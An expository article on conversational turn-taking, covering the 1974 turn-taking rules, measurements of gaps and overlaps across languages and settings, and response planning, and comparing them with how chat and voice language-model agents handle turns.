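# Turn-Taking in Human Conversation and in Language-Model Dialogue Agents

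## What a turn is in human talk and in a chatbot

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks, when, and for how long. In ordinary conversation, one person usually speaks at a time, and the speaker changes repeatedly without anybody directing it. Sociologists, linguists and psychologists have studied how people manage this since at least the 1960s. Engineers face the same problem when they build dialogue agents, programs that converse with a person in speech or writing, because such a program needs a way to start and stop. Most dialogue agents now run on a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. Most of them use a much simpler arrangement than people do, in which the model replies after the user finishes.

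In human conversation, a turn is a stretch of talk by one participant, while in a chat program it is an entry in a list. A human turn ends when another participant takes over or the conversation lapses, and nobody knows beforehand how long it will be or who will speak next.

### The 1974 model

Most later work on human turn-taking starts from the account that Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson published in 1974 in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. They had studied tape recordings of natural conversation for some six years, and they began with facts that they thought anyone could observe. Overwhelmingly, one party talks at a time. Overlap, when two or more people speak at once, is common but short. Yet participants don't decide in advance the order of speakers, how long a turn will last, how many people will take part or what anyone will say. They wanted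 to explain how talk is so orderly when people agree on so little beforehand.

Their answer begins with the units from which speakers build turns. In English a unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word ("What?"). Crucially, a listener can tell, while a unit is still under way, roughly what it will take to complete it. They called this projection, and they left open how people do it. A speaker who gets a turn is entitled to one unit. The end of that unit is a transition relevance place, where the turn could be complete and another person may start.

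A listener may start speaking at a transition relevance place, but need not. A long turn can contain several of these places, and when the listener lets the speaker continue, a recording shows no change of speaker to mark them. To find them, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024), in *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, played recorded turns to 118 people and asked them to say "hmm" or "yes" wherever it seemed appropriate. A turn of about half a minute drew some 159 responses from an average of 59 listeners, so each listener found two or three openings that the original partner may have passed up.

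At every transition relevance place, the same three rules settle who speaks next. The numbering here follows the restatement by Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a review of the field:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, the current speaker must stop and that person must start.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. This is self-selection: starting to speak without having been addressed or chosen.
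3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

If the speaker does continue, all three rules apply again at the next transition relevance place, and so on until somebody else takes over.

The order of the turn-taking rules affects when people have to act. A speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do so before the first possible completion, because after that whoever starts first gets the turn. A listener who wants to speak has to start right at the completion, because a moment later the speaker may have continued. Sacks and colleagues used this to explain why most transitions are fast and why silences and overlaps cluster around transition relevance places.

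### The rules in a short exchange

In the invented exchange below, three friends plan a dinner. The mark ‖ stands at each transition relevance place, and words in italics overlap.

| Line | Speaker | Words | What applies at each ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben, did you book the restaurant? ‖ | Rule 1: Ana has put a question to Ben by name, so Ben speaks next. |
| 2 | Ben | Yes. ‖ For eight o'clock. ‖ | At "Yes", Ben has selected nobody and nobody starts, so Ben goes on (rule 3). At "o'clock", Cleo starts (rule 2). |
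| 3 | Cleo | That's too late for my train ‖ *actually*. ‖ | At "train", Ana starts (rule 2) just as Cleo adds a word. By "actually", Ana already has the turn. |
| 4 | Ana | *We could* ask for seven. ‖ (half a second of silence) Or there's the Thai place. ‖ | At "seven", nobody starts, and Ana goes on (rule 3). At "place", Cleo only murmurs, and Ana goes on again (rule 3). |
| 5 | Cleo | Mm-hm. | No mark, because Cleo is not taking the turn. |
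| 6 | Ana | They open at six, ‖ don't they? ‖ (looking at Ben) | At "six", nobody starts, so Ana adds a question (rule 3). The question and the look select Ben (rule 1). |
| 7 | Ben | Half past five. ‖ (a long silence) | Ben has selected nobody, nobody else starts, and Ben does not go on. The talk lapses. |

Grammar alone would mark more possible endings than these. "That's too late" could be a whole turn, and so could "We could ask", but the speaker's intonation shows that more is coming. Sacks and colleagues conceded for this reason that their syntactic description of units was only partial. Levinson and Torreira discuss a recorded story in which the teller passes several grammatically complete points without being interrupted and uses final intonation only at the end. They add that a turn may also have to be complete as an action, so that an answer, for instance, has to have answered something.

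The overlap in line 3 is consistent with the rules. Speakers often add something after a turn is complete, such as a name, a courtesy or a tag, and a listener who has timed the start well talks over it. In one of the 1974 recordings, a caller gives a name over the end of "What's yer name again please sir". Overlap also arises when two people self-select at the same place, which is likely because rule 2 gives the turn to whoever starts first. Some critics have taken the frequency of overlap as evidence against the model. Levinson and Torreira reply that much of it is of these kinds, which the model predicts, and that one speaker usually drops out quickly.

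Line 4 contains half a second of silence, and what to call it depends on what comes after. A gap is a silence between the turns of two different speakers, while a pause is a silence inside one speaker's turn. The silence after Ana said "seven" could have become a gap, but she spoke again, which made it a pause. Neither the people in the room nor a machine listening in could have classified it while it lasted. The silence after line 7 is a lapse, because everyone has had the chance to speak and nobody has used it.

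### Adjacency pairs and backchannels

Rule 1 requires a way to select a person, and saying a name is not enough. The main device is the adjacency pair, a sequence of two turns by different speakers in which the first calls for a particular kind of second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal, and a complaint for an apology or a denial. A speaker selects someone by producing the first turn of a pair and directing it at that person, by name or by gaze.

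Second parts do not select the next speaker. Ben's "Yes" in line 2 was meant for Ana, but it did not oblige Ana to speak, and Cleo could properly speak next. A speaker can still make a statement select someone by adding a tag such as "don't they?", as Ana does in line 6. Sacks and colleagues describe the tag question as a general way to end a turn when nobody else has started speaking. Short queries such as "What?" or "Who?" select whoever spoke last, without needing a name. The researchers traced a bias in group talk to these queries. The turn tends to go back to the previous speaker, and two people can end up talking mostly to each other.

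Once a first part, such as a question, has selected someone to speak next, any silence that follows is attributed to that person. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone call in which the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, the caller says "Probably not," treating the delay as a reply. People can draw such conclusions because the usual gap between turns is so short, around a fifth of a second on average.

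Cleo's "mm-hm" in line 5 is a backchannel, a short signal that shows listening without claiming the floor, which is the acknowledged right to speak at a given moment. Ana continues her turn. Backchannels still require good timing. According to Umair and colleagues, people place them at transition relevance places, whereas an interruption is noticeable because it can fall anywhere.

All this gives people a reason to listen besides politeness. Anyone who might be willing to speak next has to follow each utterance to its end, if only to learn whether the speaker has selected them or someone else. The next turn shows how its speaker understood the last one. By answering, Ben shows that he took line 1 as a question. If he had misheard, Ana could have corrected him at once.

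The number of people in a conversation also changes the incentives. With two, a listener who passes up a chance to speak can be sure of another. With three, someone else may speak next, so people who want to speak start earlier and speakers keep their turns shorter. With four, the conversation can split into two.

### How far to trust the model

Sacks and colleagues wrote that their model was certainly wrong or insufficient in several respects. They were more confident that the right model would be one in which the participants themselves allocate turns, one at a time, each responding to what the others do. Their evidence for languages other than English consisted only of some Thai and New Guinea creole material and the impressions of linguists who had heard the argument, and they said that only further recordings could decide the matter.

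Starkey Duncan proposed a rival account at the time. Working from videotaped dialogues, he argued that the current speaker controls the change of turn by giving signals, such as a drop in pitch, a drawn-out last syllable or the end of a gesture. Levinson and Torreira consider that view largely superseded, though they credit it with drawing attention to visual cues. They object that the signals have no fixed meaning. In English, a level pitch at the end of a phrase usually indicates that the speaker is keeping the turn, but in "Are you leaving, or…" it indicates that the speaker is handing it over. Listeners therefore can't rely on cues alone and have to understand the utterance.

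The 1974 paper also compares conversation with other ways of organising talk, based on how far in advance turns are allocated. In a formal debate, the rules allocate every turn before anyone speaks. In a meeting, the chair speaks first and after each speaker, and uses those turns to allocate the others. Conversation is at the opposite end of the scale from debate, with each turn allocated only as the previous one is ending.

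### What a turn is for a chat model

A language model on its own has no turns. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a likely continuation. Developers make it into a chat model by training it further on text laid out as a series of messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, describes this format. Each message has a role, which identifies the speaker, and content, which holds the words. The usual roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions. Software called a chat template then converts the list of messages into a single sequence, with special tokens to mark where each message starts or ends and whose it is. These markers are a convention, and they differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which different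 developers trained from the same base model. Either model would do badly with the other's markers.

A single exchange then goes as follows:

1. The user types something and presses send.
2. The application adds it to the list as a user message and calls the model. In the basic arrangement the model's server keeps no record between calls, so, as Anthropic, in *Messages examples*, tells developers, the application sends the whole history every time.
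3. The template turns the list into one sequence and adds the marker that opens an assistant message.
4. The model produces tokens until it produces one that ends the turn, or until it reaches a length limit.
5. The application displays the reply, and the model does nothing more until the next call.

The turn changes hands at the third step. Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves out the opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. So the software starts the reply and the model continues it, whereas Cleo finds an opening in line 2 and takes it.

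Companies that sell access to models describe the service in the same terms. In *Chat*, its reference page for developers, OpenAI describes a call in which the developer sends a list of messages and the model "will return a response". Anthropic explains in *Create a Message* that it trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and that its system combines consecutive messages from the same side into one turn. If a user sends three short messages over ten minutes and the application passes them on together, the model receives one turn with no sign of the ten minutes, since a user message contains a role and content but no field for the time. Unless a developer writes the time into the text, a reply after two seconds looks the same as a reply after two days.

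The model also has no ordinary way to give no reply. The nearest thing is an empty reply, in which the model produces two or three tokens with no content and ends its turn. Anthropic acknowledges in *Stop reasons and fallback* that this sometimes happens, mostly after the model has used a tool (an outside program such as a calculator) and received the result. Anthropic treats it as a fault. It tells developers how to arrange their messages to prevent it and suggests, as a last resort, adding a user message that reads "Please continue". The surrounding software has no use for an empty reply, so developers who want an agent that sometimes holds back have to build that in themselves, for instance by having the model output a code word for "no reply" that the application then hides.

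### The gap between the two

The chat format keeps rule 1 of the 1974 rules and largely drops the others. Each user message selects the model as the next speaker, and each reply hands the turn back to the user. Rule 2 has no counterpart, because the model cannot start unless the software calls it. Rule 3 has almost no counterpart, because the model cannot add to a reply half a minute after it has ended, and Hugging Face notes that most models do not support several assistant messages in a row. The format also treats everything the user writes as the first part of an adjacency pair, so the model replies even to "ok, thanks", which could well have ended a conversation between two people.

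This puts a chatbot close to the debate end of the scale, since the order of speakers is fixed in advance. For many purposes that makes little difference. Levinson and Torreira point out that with only two parties, the other person is selected by default. Someone who types a question and waits for the answer also doesn't need rules 2 and 3. Sacks and colleagues observed that turns get longer as more of the order is fixed in advance. Chatbots tend to write several paragraphs at a time, which fits that pattern, although the way developers train them could explain it just as well.

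The arrangement becomes a problem when the exchange moves into speech, involves a group, or goes on for days. People decide on timing, overlap, choice of speaker and silence as they talk, by watching each other. A turn-based model takes in a complete user turn before it produces its own, so the software around it has to handle those decisions. In a written chat, pressing send settles most of them. Speech has no send button, so developers added a substitute. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's earlier voice systems used a small separate program, a turn detector, to detect when the user had finished. The much larger language model could begin only after that. The detector cut the user off if it triggered too early and made the reply sluggish if it triggered too late.

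In late 2026, text chat still alternates between user and assistant turns, and Anthropic describes this format for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Voice chat no longer has to alternate. Since July, ChatGPT's voice mode has run on a full-duplex model, which processes incoming speech while it produces speech (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). Outside developers got access in September (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). However, ChatGPT's display and parts of its safety and analytics systems still work on separate user and assistant messages. Uberti and Malkani report that a server therefore divides the continuous talk into turns afterward. It estimates who had the floor and often leaves out the model's own "mm-hm".

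## Measuring gaps and overlaps in human conversation

Much like OpenAI's server, researchers who time human conversation work out where one person's turn ended and another's began. They do this afterward from a continuous recording, ideally with a separate channel for each speaker. The researchers, or a program, mark the stretches of speech on each channel and ignore the shortest silences, which are common within speech. A consonant such as "p" or "t" can be silent for up to 180 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). In an analysis of Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in English, Levinson and Torreira split a speaker's talk only at silences of 180 ms or more. This gave them 50,510 stretches of speech, averaging 1.7 seconds.

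At each change of speaker they calculated the floor transfer offset:

floor transfer offset = start of the next speaker's speech − end of the previous speaker's speech

A positive offset is a gap and a negative offset is an overlap. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, trace this single scale to a 1938 study that used the name "response time". Other researchers have averaged gaps and overlaps separately, which makes their figures hard to compare.

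### A worked example

The times below, in seconds, belong to an invented exchange.

| Speaker | Words | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Did the parcel come? | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Ben | It came this morning, I think. | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Ana | Then I'll pick it up on my way home from work | 3.45 | 6.40 |
| Ben | Mm-hm. | 4.90 | 5.25 |
| Ana | if you're in. | 6.90 | 7.60 |

Ana's question ends at 1.80 and Ben starts at 2.00, so the offset is 2.00 − 1.80 = +0.20 seconds, a gap of 200 ms. Ana starts speaking again at 3.45, before Ben finishes saying "I think" at 3.60, so the offset is 3.45 − 3.60 = −0.15 seconds, an overlap of 150 ms. Ben's "mm-hm" begins and ends while Ana is talking, and Ana carries on. It has no offset because Ben doesn't take the floor. Levinson and Torreira call this a within-overlap, and they call an overlap in which the floor changes hands a between-overlap. The half-second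 silence after "work" is a pause because Ana speaks both before and after it.

The procedure depends only on who is audible, which can mislead. If Ben had murmured from 6.55 to 6.80 instead, during Ana's pause, it would have counted two floor transfers, at +150 and +100 ms, even though he was not claiming the floor. Heldner and Edlund point out that large studies generally work this way, counting a turn as over when the speaker changes without checking for a transition relevance place.

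### How often people overlap

The Switchboard analysis covered 348 two-person calls, totaling about 38 hours. One person was speaking for 77% of the time, nobody for 19.2%, and both for 3.8%. About 30% of floor transfers involved an overlap, but these overlaps took up little of the total time because they were short. Their most common length was 96 ms, and the median was 205 ms.

Levinson and Torreira then examined 200 randomly chosen overlaps by hand, half at changes of speaker and half within a turn. In 73%, one of the two people was producing a backchannel or a brief "yeah" or "right". In 37%, the current speaker had passed a transition relevance place in the previous half second. In 29%, the two had started almost together after a silence. About 95% of the overlaps had at least one of six such features, and Levinson and Torreira concluded that the vast majority fit the 1974 rules. The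 backchannel figure supports this conclusion well. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't report how often a randomly chosen moment of talk would have met the same broad criteria.

Heldner and Edlund found more overlap when they studied Dutch conversations and English and Swedish recordings of the Map Task, in which two people with slightly different maps have to reproduce a route by talking. Levinson and Torreira report that about 40% of the speaker changes were overlaps, counting anything longer than 10 ms. The offsets peaked at around 200 ms in all three collections, with 41% to 45% above 200 ms and 70% to 82% below 500 ms.

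Fewer than 1% of speaker changes had a gap or overlap of less than 10 ms. Heldner and Edlund took this as evidence against the idea that speakers aim for no gap and no overlap, which bears on whether people predict the end of a turn or react to it. Levinson and Torreira reply that the standard is unrealistic. Heldner later showed that listeners do not perceive gaps or overlaps shorter than about 120 ms. By that measure, the people recorded would not have noticed many of the short gaps and overlaps.

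Pauses tend to be longer than gaps, by about 140 ms on average in one large sample that Levinson and Torreira cite. They attribute the difference to the order of the turn-taking rules, under which a speaker who might continue first gives the others a chance to start.

A turn-based voice system can leave gaps but cannot make the brief, well-placed overlaps that people make. A full-duplex system can also overlap, but to match people it would have to keep its overlaps short and place them mostly where people do.

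### Averages across languages

In the best-known comparison of languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed responses to yes–no questions in video recordings of informal conversation. They studied ten languages, some with many millions of speakers and some from small indigenous communities, using between 95 and 247 questions from each. The overall average offset was 208 ms, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later review. Averages ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, with English at 236 ms. The most common offset was between 0 and 200 ms in every language.

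In every language studied, people responded sooner when they answered the question than when they failed to, and sooner when they confirmed something than when they denied it. They also responded sooner when the response included a nod or another visible movement, and when the questioner was looking at them. Anthropologists had described much larger differences between cultures, including some in which people supposedly leave long silences routinely. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to timing that a difference of a fraction of a second feels like a different way of conversing.

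In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) used recordings that linguists make to document the world's languages. Cosper and Pika (2025) report in *Human turn-taking development* that the study timed turn-taking in 24 languages, with at least 1,000 turns in each, and found an average of 59 ms, with less variation between languages.

Stivers and colleagues timed only responses to questions, but this does not seem to explain why the two averages differ. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld also timed questions and answers separately in ten languages, and the average did not change radically. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, cites a similar check on Dutch, in which responses to questions were neither reliably faster nor slower than a random sample of other turns. Other possible explanations are the choice of languages, the kinds of recording, and the way annotators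 marked the edges of turns. Annotation could easily matter, since the two averages are only 150 ms apart. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2022), in *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology*, describe timing checks for such corpora, but nobody seems to have settled where the difference comes from.

### Why other averages differ

Other discrepancies are easier to explain. Published averages for Dutch include −78, 108 and 380 ms. The 380 ms average covers only gaps, while the other two also count overlaps as negative numbers, which lowers the average. The −78 ms figure comes from dialogues without eye contact, and the 108 ms figure comes from the responses to questions that Stivers and colleagues filmed.

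The type of average also matters, because gaps have no upper limit and a few long ones can raise the mean a lot. Offsets of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 1,800 ms have a mean of 500 ms and a median of 200 ms, and only the median resembles a typical reply. In an early study of sixteen calls between American friends, the mean gap was between 345 and 456 ms, depending on how sensitive the speech detector was, while the median was between 264 and 347 ms. Heldner and Edlund recommend medians, or means calculated on the logarithms of the durations, which give less weight to the extremes.

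Researchers also disagree about when a turn starts. Stivers and colleagues counted an audible breath before the first word, or an early nod, as the start of a response. Kendrick did not count the breath, so a reply that begins with one has a longer gap in Kendrick's figures.

Researchers often do not class backchannels as turns, according to the review *Timing in Conversation*. In *Very short utterances and timing in turn-taking*, Heldner, Edlund and colleagues (2011) found that people time very short utterances more precisely than longer ones. When the researchers removed the intervals next to those utterances, the average interval moved closer to zero but the spread grew. In *Measuring Turn-Taking Offsets in Human-Human Dialogues*, Lunsford, Heeman and Rennie (2016) report that interruptions, simultaneous starts and late backchannels can make turn-taking look more disorderly than it is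 unless researchers treat them separately.

Anyone comparing an agent with people must therefore calculate both sets of figures the same way. The most stable result is the peak at around 200 ms, which recurs in several languages and settings. But an agent that always answered after exactly 200 ms would match only the peak. People sometimes answer earlier or later, and the difference is often meaningful.

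### When two people want the floor

Most overlaps need no resolution. Nobody has to stop for an "mm-hm", and an overlap with the last syllable of a turn ends before anyone can react. Speakers compete when both want the turn, for instance because they started together after a silence.

Suppose Ana begins "We could ask" just as Ben begins "They've got a". If neither stops at once, they compete syllable by syllable until one does. According to Levinson and Torreira, a speaker who wants to keep the turn may slow down, speak louder or repeat syllables and words. Ana might say "We could, we COULD ask for seven", and Ben stops after "a". The repetition also lets Ben hear the beginning of Ana's turn again without talking over it.

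Such contests were uncommon on the telephone. In about a fifth of the 200 overlaps from Switchboard, a speaker abandoned an unfinished utterance, and in 8% somebody repeated a syllable or word. Of the 58 near-simultaneous starts, 35 involved a backchannel and 14 ended with one person giving up. All the calls were between two people, so they are weak evidence about overlap in groups, where more people can start at once.

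### What a delay conveys

The caller in the previous section took two seconds of silence as a "no", but much shorter delays can also carry information. Conversation analysts call a response dispreferred when it goes against what the previous turn was seeking, as when somebody declines an invitation. Levinson and Torreira review studies of the timing of such responses. Once a gap exceeds 300 ms, a plain acceptance becomes less likely, and even people who accept are more likely to say something like "Yes, but…". Gaps of 700 ms or more are associated with dispreferred responses. In experiments, a gap of 600 ms was enough to make listeners suspect an unwelcome answer.

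A delay can also mean that the listener has not heard or understood. Kendrick timed 169 turns that dealt with such trouble, mostly requests such as "What?" or "Who?", in more than nine hours of video of English-speaking friends and relatives. These turns came most often after about 700 ms, the same delay that can precede a refusal. In one case, a woman says that someone called Phillips got drunk at a reception, and her mother asks "Who?" after 514 ms.

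Kendrick argues that people use the extra time before a listener asks for clarification. The listener may still work out what the speaker said, or the speaker may notice the problem and fix it unprompted. The listener can also look puzzled before speaking. Requests that pointed to the problem, such as "Who?", tended to come sooner than an open "What?". Outright corrections were rare and usually came without delay.

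A voice assistant that takes 700 ms to reply is therefore as slow as a person who is about to refuse or has misheard. The studies involved only people, so they don't show whether users interpret a machine's delay the same way.

### Quick replies and felt connection

Faster replies are also associated with a stronger feeling of connection. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (*Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, 2022) asked 66 people to hold ten-minute conversations about whatever they liked, mostly with strangers. Each person then watched a video of the conversation and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Across 322 conversations, those with faster replies received higher ratings. Within a conversation, people also felt more connected during half-minute periods with faster replies, though this effect was much smaller. People's feelings of connection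 were better predicted by their partner's speed than by their own. The pattern within conversations also appeared in 65 conversations between close friends.

These results do not separate cause from effect. As Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, people who get on well may find it easier to anticipate each other and so reply faster. In a further experiment, they took six clips of about ten turns each and changed only the response times, cutting them to a fifth or doubling them. About 450 online listeners rated the pairs as more connected, and as enjoying the conversation more, in the fast versions than in the original clips. Doubling the response times lowered the ratings for enjoyment, but the drop in connection was not statistically significant. So timing alone can change how a conversation seems to outsiders, but the experiment did not test whether it changes how the participants feel.

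Templeton and colleagues call a fast response an "honest signal" because replies within 250 ms leave no time for conscious control. That argument would not apply to a dialogue agent, since its developers can choose how long it waits.

*Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, examined gaps of more than two seconds. Between strangers, these gaps marked moments of disconnection, and independent raters found longer ones more awkward. Friends had more long gaps and felt more connected when they occurred. Their gaps also contained more genuine laughter and were less likely to come before a change of topic. An assistant that treats every long silence as a problem would misjudge many silences between friends.

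### Variation between languages, groups and settings

Some of the longest silences reported in the literature come from speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. Gardner and Mushin (2015), in *Expanded transition spaces*, studied conversations among five elderly women. In one extract, three of them sit on a porch and leave 1.3 to 4.5 seconds between almost all of their turns. They fiddle with small objects, and one takes a drink, but nothing suggests that anyone finds the silences awkward.

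Gardner and Mushin found that the women allocated turns largely as the 1974 model predicts, and that their long silences differed in length depending on whether the speaker had selected someone to speak next. They therefore disagree with an earlier researcher's proposal that Aboriginal Australians follow different rules, under which people "broadcast" talk to everyone present without addressing anybody in particular. They see some evidence that the women tolerated silence more than speakers of any of the ten languages that Stivers and colleagues measured. But they also found long silences in two conversations between Anglo-Australian couples who were at home alone in the evening. They suspect that the situation matters more than the culture, because people who know each other well and have nothing to get done feel little pressure to keep talking. This remains a hypothesis because it rests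 on only five women and two couples.

In sign languages, the measured timing of turns depends on which hand movements are counted. Signers can watch while they sign, which might lead them to overlap more than speakers, and some researchers have claimed that they do. In *Turn-timing in signed conversations*, de Vos, Torreira and Levinson (2015) timed 190 questions and answers in Sign Language of the Netherlands. They divided each sign into up to four phases, in which the hands move into position, make the stroke that forms the sign, sometimes hold it, and then withdraw. When they counted all of this movement, the average offset was −812 ms and 82% of answers overlapped the question. When they measured from the last stroke of the question to the first stroke of the answer, the average was +307 ms, the most common value was 227 ms, and about 30% of answers overlapped by 120 ms or more. These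 stroke-to-stroke figures are within the range for spoken languages.

The result depends on ignoring preparation and withdrawal. De Vos and colleagues defend this choice by comparing preparation to what speakers do before they make a sound, which other people mostly cannot perceive apart from an intake of breath. The comparison is reasonable, but it had not yet been tested on signers' own perception of gaps and overlaps, and the study covered only questions and answers.

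*Turn-timing in conversations between autistic adults* (Wehrle, Cangemi and colleagues, 2023) compared seven pairs of autistic adults with seven pairs of non-autistic adults. All spoke German and did the Map Task with a screen between them. The most common offset was 200 ms in both groups. The autistic pairs had a higher mean, 317 ms against 238 ms, but the sample was too small to establish an overall difference. The groups differed clearly before the pairs discovered that their maps did not match, usually after about two minutes. Until then, the mean was 511 ms for the autistic pairs and 191 ms for the others. Afterwards, it was 299 ms and 243 ms.

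Earlier studies mostly reported longer gaps in conversations with autistic people. Wehrle and colleagues note that nearly all of these studies involved children or adolescents, who usually spoke with a non-autistic partner, and that some of the conversations were more like interviews. Some of the reported slowness may therefore reflect the situation or the mismatch between partners. Their own study covers only verbally able adults doing a structured task.

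Young children respond more slowly than any of these adults. Levinson and Torreira report that babies and their caregivers alternate sounds at intervals of about 1.5 seconds at three months and 0.8 seconds some months later. The gap then grows as children start to use words and is still around a second at age five.

The same person's timing also changes from one conversation to another. Heldner and Edlund list studies in which people left shorter gaps in arguments than in friendly chats, and longer gaps when a task was difficult or unfamiliar. People also adjust to each other. Levinson and Torreira cite evidence that a speaker's typical gap changes with a new partner.

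People tend to reply faster on the telephone than face to face, although one study with eye contact found the opposite. *Durational aspects of turn-taking in spontaneous face-to-face and telephone dialogues* reports that pauses in Dutch face-to-face conversation lasted up to four times as long as those in comparable telephone calls. Levinson and Torreira cite figures showing that 20% of speaker changes involved an overlap face to face, compared with 27% on the telephone. A likely reason is that people who can see each other have other ways to show that they are still engaged.

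Although people on video calls can see each other, they find it harder to keep gaps short, according to an article for general readers from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. When twenty German speakers did spot-the-difference puzzles in pairs, both their gaps and their overlaps were longer over Zoom than face to face.

Transmission delay would produce both longer gaps and more overlaps. Suppose sound takes 150 ms to travel each way. Ben hears the end of Ana's turn 150 ms late, answers after a normal 200 ms, and his answer takes another 150 ms to arrive. Ana therefore hears a gap of 500 ms, although Ben left only 200 ms. If she starts again during that wait, neither of them can hear the overlap until after it has begun. A voice assistant that runs on a distant server has the same transmission delays, plus the time the model needs to produce a reply.

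## How people know when to start speaking

A voice assistant needs time to produce a reply, but so does a person, and a person needs far more than the 200 ms that usually separates two turns. Psychologists have measured this mostly by showing people a picture and timing how soon they begin to name it. Levinson and Torreira cite an estimate of 600 ms for a single word:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
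| Decide which concept to express | 175 |
| Find the word | 75 |
| Retrieve its sounds | 80 |
| Arrange the sounds into syllables | 125 |
| Prepare the movements of speech | 145 |

Three words take about 900 ms to prepare, and a simple sentence describing a scene takes about 1,500 ms. If anything, these figures are low, because in most of the experiments people had practised the pictures and words beforehand. Someone who answers after 200 ms must therefore usually have begun preparing the answer while the other person was still talking. Sacks and colleagues drew that conclusion in 1974.

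### A two-second question and its answer

Levinson and Torreira propose that listeners plan a reply early, hold it, and launch it late. The table applies their proposal to an invented two-second question spoken at seven syllables a second. The times are illustrative.

| Seconds | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.7 | Do you want a lift | Recognises that Ana is making an offer |
| 0.7–1.3 | to the station | Learns enough to decide |
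| 1.3–1.8 | tomorrow mor- | Chooses "Please", retrieves its sounds and holds it ready, while still listening |
| 1.8–2.0 | -ning? | Hears the grammar and intonation come to an end, and launches the word |
| 2.0–2.2 | (silence) | Mouth and voice start to move |
| 2.2 | | Please. |

If Ben had waited for the silence, he would have needed about 200 ms to be sure of it and another 600 ms to prepare his word. Ana would have heard nothing until the 2.8-second mark, a gap long enough to suggest a refusal.

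Ben cannot plan a reply to an offer until he recognizes it as an offer. Listeners seem to work this out quickly. In an experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, people heard the sentence "I have a credit card" after different openings, which made it an answer, an offer or a way of turning down an offer. Their brain activity often differed between these uses within the first 400 ms. Early recognition isn't always possible, though. According to *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions*, sometimes only a rise in pitch at the end marks a turn as a question.

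Ben also doesn't need to know exactly how Ana's sentence will end before he starts planning his reply. *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* contrasts this idea with a stricter one, that listeners can't start planning until they can predict the precise end of the turn.

Levinson and Torreira support their proposal with the distribution of gaps between turns. The most common transition is a short gap. It would be an overlap or no gap at all if people spoke as soon as they had a reply ready, and a gap of half a second or more if they began planning only when they heard the end of the other person's turn coming.

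### Planning in mid-turn

The most direct evidence comes from *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question* (Bögels, Magyari and Levinson, 2015), which used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the brain activity of 24 Dutch speakers while a quizmaster asked them questions. The questions were recorded so that everyone heard the same thing, but the feedback was live. Each question had two versions, one with the clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and one with the clue at the end ("Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?").

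On average, people answered 640 ms after the end of an early-clue question and 950 ms after a late-clue one, so they had done some of the preparation while listening. The EEG gave a better idea of when they did this. About half a second after the clue, whether it came early or late, the signal changed in a way that Bögels and colleagues attribute to planning an answer. They traced this change largely to brain areas used to produce words. Around the same time, a second change suggested that attention was moving from listening to planning.

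Another group of 30 people only had to remember the questions. Their EEG showed a smaller version of the first change, mainly in areas associated with attention. More than 90% of them said they had tried to work out the answers anyway, so the difference between the groups probably comes from preparing to speak rather than from knowing the answer.

Listeners also prepare earlier when they can guess what is coming. In a 2014 experiment by Magyari and colleagues, which Levinson and Torreira describe, people heard turns from real conversations and pressed a button when they expected each turn to end. The researchers had sorted the turns into predictable and unpredictable ones by cutting them off at various points and asking other people for the missing words. In the predictable turns, the EEG showed signs of preparation about halfway through, about 1,200 ms before the end. This fits Magyari and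 De Ruiter's (2008) suggestion that people can time the end of a turn because they have guessed its last words. But the participants were preparing to press a button, which takes much less planning than a spoken reply.

People don't always plan what they'll say as early as they could. *Timing in Conversation* describes an experiment by Sjerps and Meyer in which participants heard a description of four objects and then described four others in the same way. They could see all eight from the start, but they usually looked at their own four only when the other speaker was about to name the last object. Bögels and colleagues object that the second description didn't depend on the first the way an answer depends on a question, and that the other speaker's pictures may have held people's attention.

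Waiting to plan a reply may also be sensible. *Working Together*, a review, calls early planning surprising, because listening and planning both take mental effort and people might be expected to avoid doing them together. Experiments reviewed in *Timing in Conversation* show that incoming speech makes planning slower and more prone to error. It seems likely that people often plan while the other person is still speaking, but that when they start depends on the task.

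Planning early doesn't guarantee a quick answer either. Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022) note in *Overrated gaps* that early clues in the quiz came about 1,700 ms sooner than late ones, but answers came only about 300 ms sooner. They suspect that people had not finished planning when the question ended.

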